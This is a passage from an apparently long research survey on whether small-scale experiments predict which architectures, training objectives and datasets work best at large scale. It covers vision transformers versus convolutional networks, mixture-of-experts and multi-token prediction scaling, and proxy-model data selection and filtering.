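The best ViT was 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the ResNet when pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the smallest dataset, almost level with it on the middle one, and half a point ahead on JFT-300M, the largest. Higher image resolution and parameter averaging raised ViT-Huge's accuracy to 88.55%. Pretraining ViT-Huge took 2,500 TPU core-days, compared with 9,900 for the ResNet. The ranking of the ViTs also changed with dataset size. ViT-Large did worse than ViT-Base with ImageNet-1k but three points better with JFT-300M, so a researcher with only the small dataset would have rejected both the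 new design and its larger version.

The three datasets in this table differ in their images and labels as well as their size, and the models were trained more on the larger ones. On ImageNet-1k, the ViTs processed 1.3 million images 300 times, or about 390 million image views. On JFT-300M, the two larger ViTs processed about 4.2 billion.

In a second experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the source of the images fixed by training both designs on random subsets of JFT-300M, with 9, 30 and 90 million images, and on the full set. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute on 9 million images, but better on 90 million and above. A larger pair showed the same pattern, which places the crossover somewhere between 9 and 90 million images. To compare the designs themselves, the team used the same hyperparameters throughout. Its only added protection against memorization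 on the small subsets was early stopping, which means using each model's best result from any point in training. The limited protection probably hurt the ViTs more, since they memorized small datasets more readily.

When trained on all 300 million images, ViTs outperformed ResNets at both low and high compute. The smallest ViT reached 80.7% accuracy with 5.5 × 10^19 FLOPs, while a ResNet trained with 5.0 × 10^19 reached 77.5%. Averaged over five test datasets, ViTs needed two to four times less compute for the same accuracy. On ImageNet alone, interpolating between the published results gives a factor of roughly two at both 82% and 87% accuracy, so the advantage hardly changed as accuracy rose. A researcher with a very large dataset could therefore have found the ViT's advantage using a small model and little compute.

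In the same experiments, passing the image through convolutional layers before the transformer helped less as compute increased. These hybrid models reached 84.9% accuracy with about 10^20 FLOPs, while pure ViTs with twice that compute were still slightly lower. At around 1.6 × 10^21 FLOPs, both kinds reached 87.1%.

### How much could a better recipe replace?

Two months later, Touvron, Cord and colleagues at Facebook trained the ViT-Base design on ImageNet-1k alone and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1% at the same image resolution. They called the resulting model DeiT (*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, 2020). Its main training run took 53 hours on eight GPUs.

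Most of the improvement came from *augmentation*, which randomly alters the training images so that the network rarely processes exactly the same picture twice. The recipe distorted images, erased parts of them, blended pairs of images together with their labels (Mixup) and pasted a rectangle from one image into another (CutMix). It also used *regularization*, which discourages memorization, for example by skipping random layers during training. Without Mixup and CutMix, accuracy at the lower training resolution fell from 81.8% to 75.8%, a larger drop than the original gap between the ViT and the ResNet.

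Convolutional networks also benefit from good training recipes. Xiao found that removing a single regularization term lowers a small ResNet's ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 70.3%. When Touvron and colleagues trained a modern convolutional network of about DeiT's size with a similar recipe, it reached 82.9%, against 81.8% for DeiT at the same resolution. DeiT therefore closed most of the gap on 1.3 million images but did not overtake convolutional networks.

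Experiments with *distillation*, in which a student network learns from the answers of a trained teacher, also gave evidence that the transformer's missing assumptions mattered. A transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a transformer student with 81.9%, but a convolutional teacher with 81.7% produced one with 82.7%. The teachers were almost equally accurate, so the second student probably learned some of the convolutional network's assumptions from its answers.

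An experiment with a different optimizer supports the view that the original ViT memorized too much. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (Chen, Hsieh and Gong, 2021) compared ViT-Base with a ResNet that ran at about the same speed. After ordinary training on ImageNet-1k, the ViT had a lower loss than the ResNet on the training images (0.65 against 0.86) but classified fewer new images correctly (74.6% against 78.5%). An optimizer that looks for parameters whose close neighbours also have a low loss helped the ViT more, raising its accuracy to 79.9% and the ResNet's to 79.3%. A hybrid with convolutional layers gained about half as much as the pure ViT, as one would expect if the optimizer was making up for missing inductive bias. Much larger ResNets still scored higher, at 81%.

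Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) measured how well augmentation and regularization can make up for a smaller training set in *How to train your ViT?*. They trained ViTs of several sizes with 28 combinations of these techniques. The best models trained on ImageNet-1k did about as well as the same models trained without the techniques on ImageNet-21k, which is ten times larger. With well-chosen settings and longer training, ViT-Large reached 87.1% accuracy from ImageNet-21k, matching the original ViT-Large, which was trained on over 20 times as many images from JFT-300M.

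Using augmentation and regularization to match the effect of a larger dataset took about as much compute as training on that dataset would have. When Steiner and colleagues trained models for only 30 passes over ImageNet-21k, these methods made nearly all of them worse. They helped more models after 300 passes. They could not make up for a very small dataset of about 3,000 pet photographs, where no amount of training from scratch came close to fine-tuning a pretrained model.

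In the original comparison, ViT-Large was slightly behind the ResNet on ImageNet-21k. With the new training recipe, it was 1.7 points ahead of the original ResNet result, which would mean transformers overtake ResNets at fewer than 14 million images. But Steiner and colleagues did not retrain any ResNets, which might also have improved with a better recipe.

### Convolutional networks on billions of images

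The original comparison set a new transformer against ResNets, a convolutional design from 2015. Newer convolutional networks did better. One of them, NFNet, reached 89.2% accuracy after pretraining on JFT-300M, compared with 88.55% for ViT-Huge, according to results collected in *CoAtNet* (2021). *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) changed a ResNet's training and layout step by step to resemble those of a recent transformer, while keeping the convolutions. The resulting family, ConvNeXt, competed well with transformers in accuracy and scaling.

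The most direct challenge to the claim that transformers scale better came from Google DeepMind. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained NFNets on JFT-4B, a set of about four billion labelled images, with compute budgets of 400 to 110,000 TPU core-hours. They compared the largest NFNets with published ViTs, whose training compute they estimated for the same type of chip.

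| Model | Design | Pretraining images | TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 4 billion | 110,000 | 90.3–90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 280,000 | 90.45% |

This is good evidence that convolutional networks keep improving beyond the scale where ViTs first overtook ResNets, but weaker evidence that the two designs are equal. The ViT accuracies come from other papers, whose training and fine-tuning methods differed. The NFNets were trained on a somewhat larger dataset, and their design suits this type of chip better than other chips. All four models also score within a quarter of a point of each other on a test they nearly solve, so a difference in ability might not show.

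Smith and colleagues found that the NFNets' loss on held-out images fell as a power law in compute, but they trained no ViTs whose exponent could be compared. In the original study, the ViTs' compute advantage over ResNets stayed roughly constant. Neither study shows that one design improves faster than a well-built version of the other when data is plentiful.

### Comparisons since 2025

Transformers have nevertheless become the default for large image models. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) describes them as the most widely used designs and those trained on the largest datasets. *DINOv3* (2025) presents Meta's 7-billion-parameter transformer and smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts distilled from it. This popularity makes fair comparisons harder because few convolutional networks have had comparable pretraining.

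Transformers still trail convolutional networks in recent tests on small datasets. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) compared networks trained from scratch on microscope images. Seven ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks, scored between 88.3% and 89.9%, while ViT-Base, a transformer, scored 84.8%. The best ConvNeXt had 9 million parameters, about a tenth as many as ViT-Base. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) tested a convolutional network and a ViT of nearly equal size in the same object detector for satellite images. The convolutional version led by 11 points on one dataset, and the gap was smaller on a larger one.

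Transformers sometimes beat convolutional networks even with little data. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) found that ViTs outperformed convolutional networks at all three sizes tested on ARC, a set of puzzles with small coloured grids. Attention may suit these puzzles better than small filters do because many of them depend on relations between distant cells.

Among pretrained models, the ranking changes with the task. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) used DINOv3 models to find changes between satellite images. A ConvNeXt scored 0.852 on a measure of overlap with the correct areas, and a ViT with 840 million parameters scored 0.833. In a contest on labelling every pixel of outdoor scenes, the same ViT scored 74.7%, ahead of a ConvNeXt with DINOv3-style pretraining at 70.4%. The *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) concludes that pretraining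 explains its results better than size does. A transformer with 3 billion parameters and older, supervised pretraining scored 66.1%.

The best recent sign that transformers gain more from scale than convolutional networks do comes from medical imaging. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained vision transformers (ViTs) and convolutional networks on 2.1 million three-dimensional scans by hiding most of each scan and training the network to reconstruct it. Enlarging the ViT from 205 to 674 million parameters improved its results substantially, but enlarging the convolutional network from 102 to 696 million brought no consistent benefit. The study tested only two sizes per design and used a different optimizer for each, so it can't establish a difference in scaling exponents.

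The larger ViT did best at classifying scans, retrieving similar ones and generating reports. The small convolutional network did best at outlining organs and tumours across 34 datasets, even though its final pretraining took about 500 GPU-hours, compared with 12,500 for the ViT.

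## Do other architectures and training objectives change rank as models grow?

Language-model designs do change rank as models grow, but mostly when they were nearly tied in the small test. Two other techniques are better examples of an advantage that appears only at larger scale. Mixtures of experts perform worse than ordinary transformers when both are very small and briefly trained, but in larger runs they need several times less compute to reach the same performance. Multi-token prediction, a training objective, lowered coding scores at 300 million parameters and raised them at 13 billion, though it has not produced the same gain on multiple-choice tests.

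### Ten architectures in one codebase

Researchers often report results for a new architecture at only one or two sizes. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained about 100 models of many sizes at Google, using the same software. The paper reports ten architectures and a range of 15 million to 40 billion parameters, although the largest model in its main results has 29.6 billion. The team trained every model for 524,288 steps on the same English web text, then fine-tuned the models on tests of language understanding. The table gives the pretraining loss of six designs at three of the five sizes, from about 20 million parameters (tiny) to between 2 and 3 billion (XL). The slope measures how fast pretraining performance improved with compute.

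| Design | What it changes | Tiny | Base | XL | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | – | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 0.54 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | Blends several predictions of the next token | 2.37 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 0.43 |
| Gated linear units | Adds gates inside each block | 2.35 | 1.71 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | Adds convolutions, in a layout found by automated search | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.55 | 0.44 |
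| Funnel Transformer | Shortens the sequence as it passes through the layers | 2.58 | 1.83 | 1.61 | 0.47 |
| Lightweight convolutions | Replaces attention with small filters | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.75 | 0.32 |

At the smallest size, the plain transformer, the Evolved Transformer and lightweight convolutions had almost the same loss. At the largest size, the Evolved Transformer's loss was 0.06 higher than the plain transformer's and the convolutional model's was 0.26 higher, even though they used 12% and 21% more compute per pass, respectively. With 2.3 billion parameters, the convolutional model only matched a plain transformer with 223 million.

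A different test would have revealed the convolutions' weakness even in small models. After fine-tuning, the tiny convolutional model scored 51.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, while the tiny transformer scored 69.3. Tay and colleagues suggest that some of these tasks require comparing distant parts of the input, which convolutions do poorly. The Evolved Transformer was harder to judge from small models, because it scored 0.3 points above the transformer on GLUE at the smallest size but 0.8 below it at the largest.

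The plain transformer had the best slope, but the mixture of softmaxes had a lower loss at all five sizes, although its XL version used 75% more compute per pass. Slope is an incomplete measure of how good a design is, because a design that starts with a low loss has less left to gain. Gated linear units had a lower slope than the plain transformer partly because their loss started 0.12 lower, a lead that was gone by the largest size.

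Models sometimes got worse at downstream tasks even as their pretraining loss improved. MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between tokens without attention, improved its loss from 2.15 to 1.61 as it grew from 67 million to 2.9 billion parameters, while its GLUE score fell from 65.4 to 57.3. ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, also got worse at the fine-tuned tasks as it grew. Tay and colleagues caution that their version also shared parameters between the two halves of the network, which may explain part of ALBERT's decline. They also say they scaled the largest Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, badly. It had a higher loss than the next size down, so the poor slope of 0.23 is not good evidence about the design.

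Models of all sizes trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones had far less data per parameter. A design that needs more data could therefore appear to scale badly. The same problem complicated the early evidence on mixtures of experts.

### How a mixture of experts works

A transformer alternates attention layers with *feed-forward* layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward layer with several networks, called experts, and a small *router*. The router takes the list of numbers x that represents a token, multiplies it by a learned table to get a score for each expert, and converts the scores into weights g. It then sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores:

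output = Σ g(i) × f(i), summed over the k chosen experts

Here f(i) is the output of expert i. With 64 full-size experts and k = 1, the layer has 64 times the parameters of an ordinary one but does about the same arithmetic for each token. Researchers therefore distinguish a model's total parameters from its *active* parameters, the ones used for a given token. A *dense* model uses all its parameters for every token. Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads.

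### Does the advantage of experts shrink or grow?

The first large scaling study found that it shrinks. For *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained 168 models with up to 512 experts, using three routing methods, and fitted a law of this form:

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

Increasing the number of experts, E, tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(b + c·log N), where N is the number of active parameters and logarithms are to base 10. (The full formula also limits the benefit of very large E.) For the best routing method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009, so tenfold more experts cut the loss by 8% in a model with 100 million active parameters, 6% at one billion and 4% at ten billion.

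The benefit disappears where log N = −b/c = 12, at about a trillion active parameters. Using unrounded coefficients, Clark and colleagues calculated a limit of 937 billion for this method, and 85 and 83 billion for the other two. These estimates are sensitive to small changes in c. Raising c from 0.0085 to 0.0095, the range that rounds to 0.009, lowers the limit from 5 trillion to 230 billion. Clark and colleagues trained all their models on 130 billion tokens. They warned that their numbers applied only to that amount of training, and expected the limit to rise with longer training. They still recommended routing for every model with up to 1.3 billion active parameters.

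Their law has no term for the amount of data or the size of each expert, as *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied both in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* and reached the opposite conclusion. They split each expert into up to 16 smaller ones and sent each token to proportionally more of them, which keeps the number of active parameters constant but allows more combinations of experts. They estimated that a well-configured mixture trained with 10^20 FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this factor exceeds 40 beyond 10^25 FLOPs. Their models had at most 3.7 billion total parameters, so the larger figure is a long extrapolation.

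Krajewski and colleagues attribute the earlier result from Clark and colleagues to its fixed training length of 130 billion tokens. They argue that this leaves both designs undertrained in a very large model, and that dense models then come out ahead. Their own fitted laws do not reproduce this. As models grow without limit, only the floor and the data term remain, and the floor is the same for both designs. The data term is 30.8·D^(−0.147) for mixtures and 26.7·D^(−0.127) for dense models, where D is the number of tokens. At 130 billion tokens, the data term is 0.72 for mixtures and 1.04 for dense models, so mixtures should still do better. Clark and colleagues also used full-size experts and put them in only every other feed-forward layer, which may have contributed to their result.

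Later work supports a gain that grows with compute. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at Ant Group and directly measured the compute-equivalent gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones, after finding suitable hyperparameters for each design. The gain grew in every configuration they tested. For a model that activates about 3% of its experts, their formula implies that the gain rises by roughly a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute.

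They fitted the formula on budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, then tested its prediction of a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOPs. A mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and 17.5 billion in total slightly outperformed a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same trillion tokens, while using less than a seventh of the compute. This is much stronger evidence than an extrapolated curve, though it covers only one pair of models.

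*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs with 10 to 300 million active parameters. Mixture-of-experts models lost to dense models in every configuration at 10 and 20 million, but even poorly configured mixtures often won from 50 million upwards. The team then gave the 10-million models 20 times as much data and the 20-million models five times as much, which brought their compute close to that of the 50-million models, and the results resembled those at 50 million. The crossover therefore depends on training compute as well as model size, and a researcher could have found the advantage with a tiny model by training it for longer.

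Small tests can also be misleading about how to build a mixture-of-experts model. Li and colleagues found that the best expert was between a quarter and half the size of an ordinary feed-forward layer at 50 million active parameters, but an eighth or less at 300 million. Krajewski and colleagues also found that larger budgets favour smaller experts. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, however, the best size hardly changed with compute, staying at about one twenty-fourth of an ordinary layer. Experts that process every token made results worse in Li's runs but slightly better in Tian's.

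Comparisons at equal compute leave out the memory needed to store inactive experts. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, ran over 280 experiments and found that mixture-of-experts models can beat dense models even under a fixed memory limit. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) notes, however, that the benefit varies strongly between downstream tasks, and that most studies keep the rest of the architecture fixed.

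These results also affect estimates of progress since the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixtures halve the compute needed at every scale. If the gain is closer to sevenfold at 10^22 FLOPs and still growing, that assumption understates the size of the improvement and its dependence on scale.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes what the model learns to do, not how it processes text. At each position t, the model predicts the next n tokens instead of one, and training minimizes the sum of the errors:

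loss at t = −Σ ln p(token at t + i), for i from 1 to n

*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which most layers form a shared trunk. A separate output layer, or *head*, predicts each of the n tokens from the trunk's output, without access to the other heads' predictions. The team removed one trunk layer for each extra head to keep the total number of parameters equal. After training, developers can discard the extra heads or use them to speed up text generation by drafting several tokens for the main head to check.

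The extra predictions may help because some tokens matter more than others. The first word of a plan, or the choice of a function in a program, determines much of what follows. If that choice is hard to predict, its consequences are also hard to predict from earlier positions, so errors connected with it add to the loss many times. Gloeckle and colleagues calculate that when a model predicts n tokens at each position, such a choice receives a weight of n(n+1)/2 and an inconsequential token a weight of n. With four tokens, the weights are 10 and 4.

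They trained models of six sizes on at least 91 billion tokens of code and tested them on two sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Parameters | MBPP, one token | MBPP, four tokens | HumanEval, one token | HumanEval, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
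| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

Multi-token prediction does worse than next-token prediction in small models and better in large ones, with the crossover at around one billion parameters. Gloeckle and colleagues think it likely that researchers had overlooked the objective because it helps only at scale. Predicting two tokens instead of four would have looked less discouraging, since it lowered the smallest model's MBPP score by only 0.1 points. The largest model scored 30.5% with either two or four.

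The advantage of predicting several tokens at once grew with model size but tended to shrink with more data. At 7 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of code, predicting four tokens added 3.8 points on MBPP and 1.2 on HumanEval. After a trillion tokens, or four passes over the data, it added 2.4 points on MBPP and nothing on HumanEval. On grade-school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict two tokens beat the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of ordinary text but trailed it after 500 billion. On six standard language benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, predicting two tokens made no difference at that size and predicting four slightly lowered scores.

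On one toy task, the advantage instead shrank as models grew. Gloeckle and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and tested whether they could complete an invented name that had appeared earlier. Predicting two tokens at once helped greatly in models with up to 30 million parameters, but not at 100 million. Their explanation is that the objective trains a model to carry information across the text, which larger models learn to do anyway.

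### Adoption, and attempts to help small models

DeepSeek-V3 soon used the objective at a much larger scale. It has 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active, and predicts two tokens at each step. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main model accepts 85% to 90% of the second predictions, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the later models that use DeepSeek's version. This adoption is only weak evidence that the objective improves learning, since faster generation is reason enough to use it. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's own comparison ignored the extra training time.

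Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, tried to remove the penalty in small models by changing the number of predicted tokens during training. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, predicting four tokens throughout raised the error on held-out text to 1.19 bits per byte, from 1.08 with ordinary training. Starting with four and dropping to one reduced the error to about 1.12 but lost the faster generation. The same schedule beat ordinary training in models that read single bytes, perhaps because the next four bytes contain much less to predict than the next four tokens. Adding heads without shortening the trunk made little difference, so the lost layers probably do not explain the penalty. All the main runs used a small dataset of 1.7 billion tokens.

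*LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the penalty at about 1.4 billion parameters. Ordinary training averaged 40.4 on 22 general tests, Gloeckle's method 39.3 and DeepSeek's 35.8, even though the multi-token models had trained on 12% to 14% more text. The paper's alternative, which trains the model to predict its own later internal states instead of specific tokens, scored 40.3, about level with ordinary training. Every kind of multi-token training in the table below helped at this size on an arithmetic puzzle that requires planning.

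| Training method | General tests, average | Planning puzzle, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| Gloeckle's method, four tokens | 39.3 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek's method | 35.8 | 55.4 |
| Predicting internal states | 40.3 | 54.0 |

At this size, then, the choice of test decides whether multi-token prediction looks like a success or a failure.

### How often did the order change?

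In Tay's comparison, six of the eleven alternatives in the main results had a higher loss than the plain transformer at every size, and one, the mixture of softmaxes, had a lower loss at every size. The other four lost their lead as the models grew. Gated linear units ended up tied with the plain transformer, while the Evolved Transformer and a second convolutional design went from slightly ahead to behind. The Switch Transformer went from far ahead (a loss of 2.01 against 2.47) to behind, but its smallest version used 2.7 times as much compute per pass as the smallest plain transformer, and the team had scaled its largest version badly.

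The six designs in the first table form 15 pairs. Between the smallest and largest sizes, three pairs reversed and one became a tie. All three reversals were among the six pairs whose losses differed by 0.08 or less at the smallest size. None of the other nine pairs reversed. The designs did not use exactly equal compute, but the pattern suggests that a clear lead in a small test is much more reliable than a narrow one.

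Multi-token prediction is an exception because it overcame a large deficit as models grew. When Gloeckle's models had 100 attempts at each MBPP problem, the smallest solved 29.9% of the problems with ordinary training and 20.1% with four-token prediction. At 13 billion parameters, the figures were 77.0% and 79.2%.

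## Do small models pick out the right training data?

Training small models on two datasets usually shows which dataset is better for a large model. In the largest public test, comparisons between models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset about 80% of the time. Small models are less reliable for deciding how strictly to filter web text, how often to repeat scarce text and how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, because the best choices change with scale. In 2020, researchers used small runs to derive a rule for dividing compute. The rule was wrong, but it shaped the largest language models for about two years.

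### How developers compare datasets

Most pretraining text comes from the web, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers can filter these pages in many ways, remove duplicates more or less strictly, and mix in other sources such as code or scientific papers. To avoid training a full-size model on every candidate dataset, a data team trains a small *proxy model* on each one, with identical settings, and ranks the datasets by the models' loss or test scores. The top-ranked dataset goes to a second team, which tunes the hyperparameters for the full-size run, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*.

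This procedure works only if the dataset that is best for small models is also best for large ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small proxy models alone cannot establish this. Testing it requires training larger models on the rejected datasets too, which companies rarely have a reason to pay for.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide*, at a scale that a research institute could afford. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They did three runs per combination, each with a different random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The project took about 820,000 GPU-hours. They ranked the datasets by the billion-parameter models' average score on ten multiple-choice tests and treated that ranking as the correct one.

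The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. Comparing the results of models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of the pairs, or 240, while guessing would be right in 150. By the standard estimate, each small run took about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run.

### What the wrong fifth means

Some of the 60 wrong choices may not be crossovers, because some datasets are so similar that chance can decide between them. For some datasets, the test scores of billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. Magnusson and colleagues saw scaling trends cross frequently, but found it hard to separate true crossovers from this noise. They also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several small model sizes. Such fits could in principle predict a crossover, but none led to better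 choices than ranking the datasets at one small size with the same compute.

A developer usually wants the best of all the candidates, but the 80% figure is the share of pairs in which the small test picked the better dataset. If the errors were spread evenly, the best of the 25 datasets would lose about five of its 24 comparisons. The errors probably fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, in which case the small test would still pick a dataset near the top. This can't be determined from the 80% figure, because every wrong choice lowers it by the same amount, whether the two datasets were nearly equal or far apart.

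The choice of test also matters. Small models' scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, ranked the datasets reliably with about 100,000 times less compute than the full-size runs, while scores on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, were almost useless at any smaller size. Small models often can't answer the questions, but training on better data may still raise the probability they give to the correct answer. When Magnusson and colleagues used that probability instead of the number of correct answers, more than 80% of their dataset choices were right on several tests, including two coding tests, with 0.01% of the full-size compute. Loss on general text is a weaker substitute, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that it correlates poorly with later test performance.

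In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found close agreement across a wider gap in compute. They trained models on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four assembled by selection algorithms, and measured the loss on six test sets. A dataset that lowered the loss of a 57-million-parameter model generally also lowered that of a 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much compute. This held even on tests where the small model did no better than guessing. When the larger model used 370 times as much compute as the smaller one, the agreement remained strong on four test sets but was weaker on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

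Ten datasets from such different sources are probably easier to rank than the 25 in DataDecide, which include several versions of the same web pages. Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxy models to choose individual documents for the larger model. Every proxy did better than random selection, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the larger model's.

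Neither project tested a model anywhere near frontier scale. The largest runs in DataDecide used little more than a millionth of Grok 4's estimated compute.

### The learning rate can change the winner

A small test can pick the wrong dataset even for a model of the same size. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a widely used filtered web dataset, and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM produced the better model at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. A team training a full-size model would tune the learning rate for its dataset, so the relevant comparison is between the datasets at their own best settings, which a test with identical settings doesn't measure.

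The effect of a single training step suggests why the ranking changes. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient of the loss on the training data and v the gradient of the loss on the test data. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss, which describes its curvature. The step changes the test loss by approximately

−η·(v·g) + (η²/2)·gᵀHg

The first term measures how much learning from the dataset also helps on the test data. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh a difference in the first term.

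Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxy models at a learning rate far too low to produce a good model, which makes the second term negligible. They ranked 23 datasets using a 125-million-parameter model and compared that ranking with one from billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. At a commonly used learning rate of 3 × 10^(−4), many datasets held very different positions in the two rankings. At 10^(−5), the rank correlation was above 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

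DataDecide set the learning rate by model size and kept it the same across datasets. Its 80% agreement between small and large models was therefore measured under fixed settings, and might differ if a training team had tuned each billion-parameter model.

### How strictly should developers filter?

A filter that improves small models can harm large ones, because good data runs out. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image–caption pairs and applied a popular filter that keeps the best 10%. When models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million examples, the model trained without the filter did better.

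By then the filtered run had used each of its pairs about 35 times, and the unfiltered run had used each of its own between three and four times. A model learns less from an example each time it returns. Goyal and colleagues represent this with a half-life τ. If b is the value of an example on first use, its value after k repetitions is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Once the good pairs have lost enough of their value, the model learns more from a new mediocre pair. In a second experiment with a different filter, the strictest setting was best for a budget of 32 million examples and the loosest for 640 million.

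Language models show a similar pattern even without repetition. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, scored web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained over 500 models on the highest-scoring pages. The best share of the text to keep rose from about 3% at 10^20 FLOPs to about 30% at 10^23, roughly following

share kept, in percent = 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25

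By this formula, tenfold more compute raises the best share of text to keep by a factor of about 1.8. The share would reach 100%, or no filtering, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, less than a tenth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. That is far beyond the range of the experiments, and the researchers warn that another formula may fit better near 100%. The starting text had also already been through some cleaning. When the researchers kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer, the best share rose much more slowly, which suggests that larger models are better at learning from mixed text.

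*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested the extreme case of no filter. It compared models of several sizes trained on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text or on one of five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. Training repeated the text as many times as improved results. The raw text was the worst of the six datasets at low compute and the best at high compute. Given enough training, it overtook all five filtered versions in models with 330 million parameters or more. For a 15-million-parameter model, it seemed unlikely ever to overtake four of the five.

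Large models even learned from documents whose words had been shuffled at random. Mohri and colleagues added such documents to the original pool, and after about 11 billion tokens of training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these mixtures than with the original pool alone. A shuffled document still contains related words, such as "France" and "Paris", and a larger model may be better at separating this information from the noise.

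A simple mathematical model makes the same point about capacity. Suppose a linear network of rank r has to learn several unrelated tasks, where σ(j) is the strength of the j-th strongest. With the best possible parameters, its avoidable error is

Σ σ(j)², summed over j > r

If r is at least the number of tasks, the sum is zero and learning from junk does not harm the network. A smaller r limits the network's capacity, so learning from junk leaves less of it for useful material.

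Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the whole web of 240 trillion tokens, raw Common Crawl would overtake RefinedWeb, a standard filtered version, at around 10^30 FLOPs. That is 2,000 times Grok 4's estimated compute, or nearly five years of compute growth at the recent rate. They extrapolated from much smaller pools. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token pool before the raw text beat RefinedWeb, but about ten passes over a 10-billion-token pool. The whole web is 24,000 times larger than that second pool, and the projection covers only dense transformers, without any later training stages. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to matter wherever compute is the bottleneck.

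These results support Forethought's suggestion that the gain from filtering fades as models grow. A test on small models may correctly show which of two filters is better at that size, but the filter chosen this way tends to be too strict for a large model.

### How often should a model repeat scarce text?

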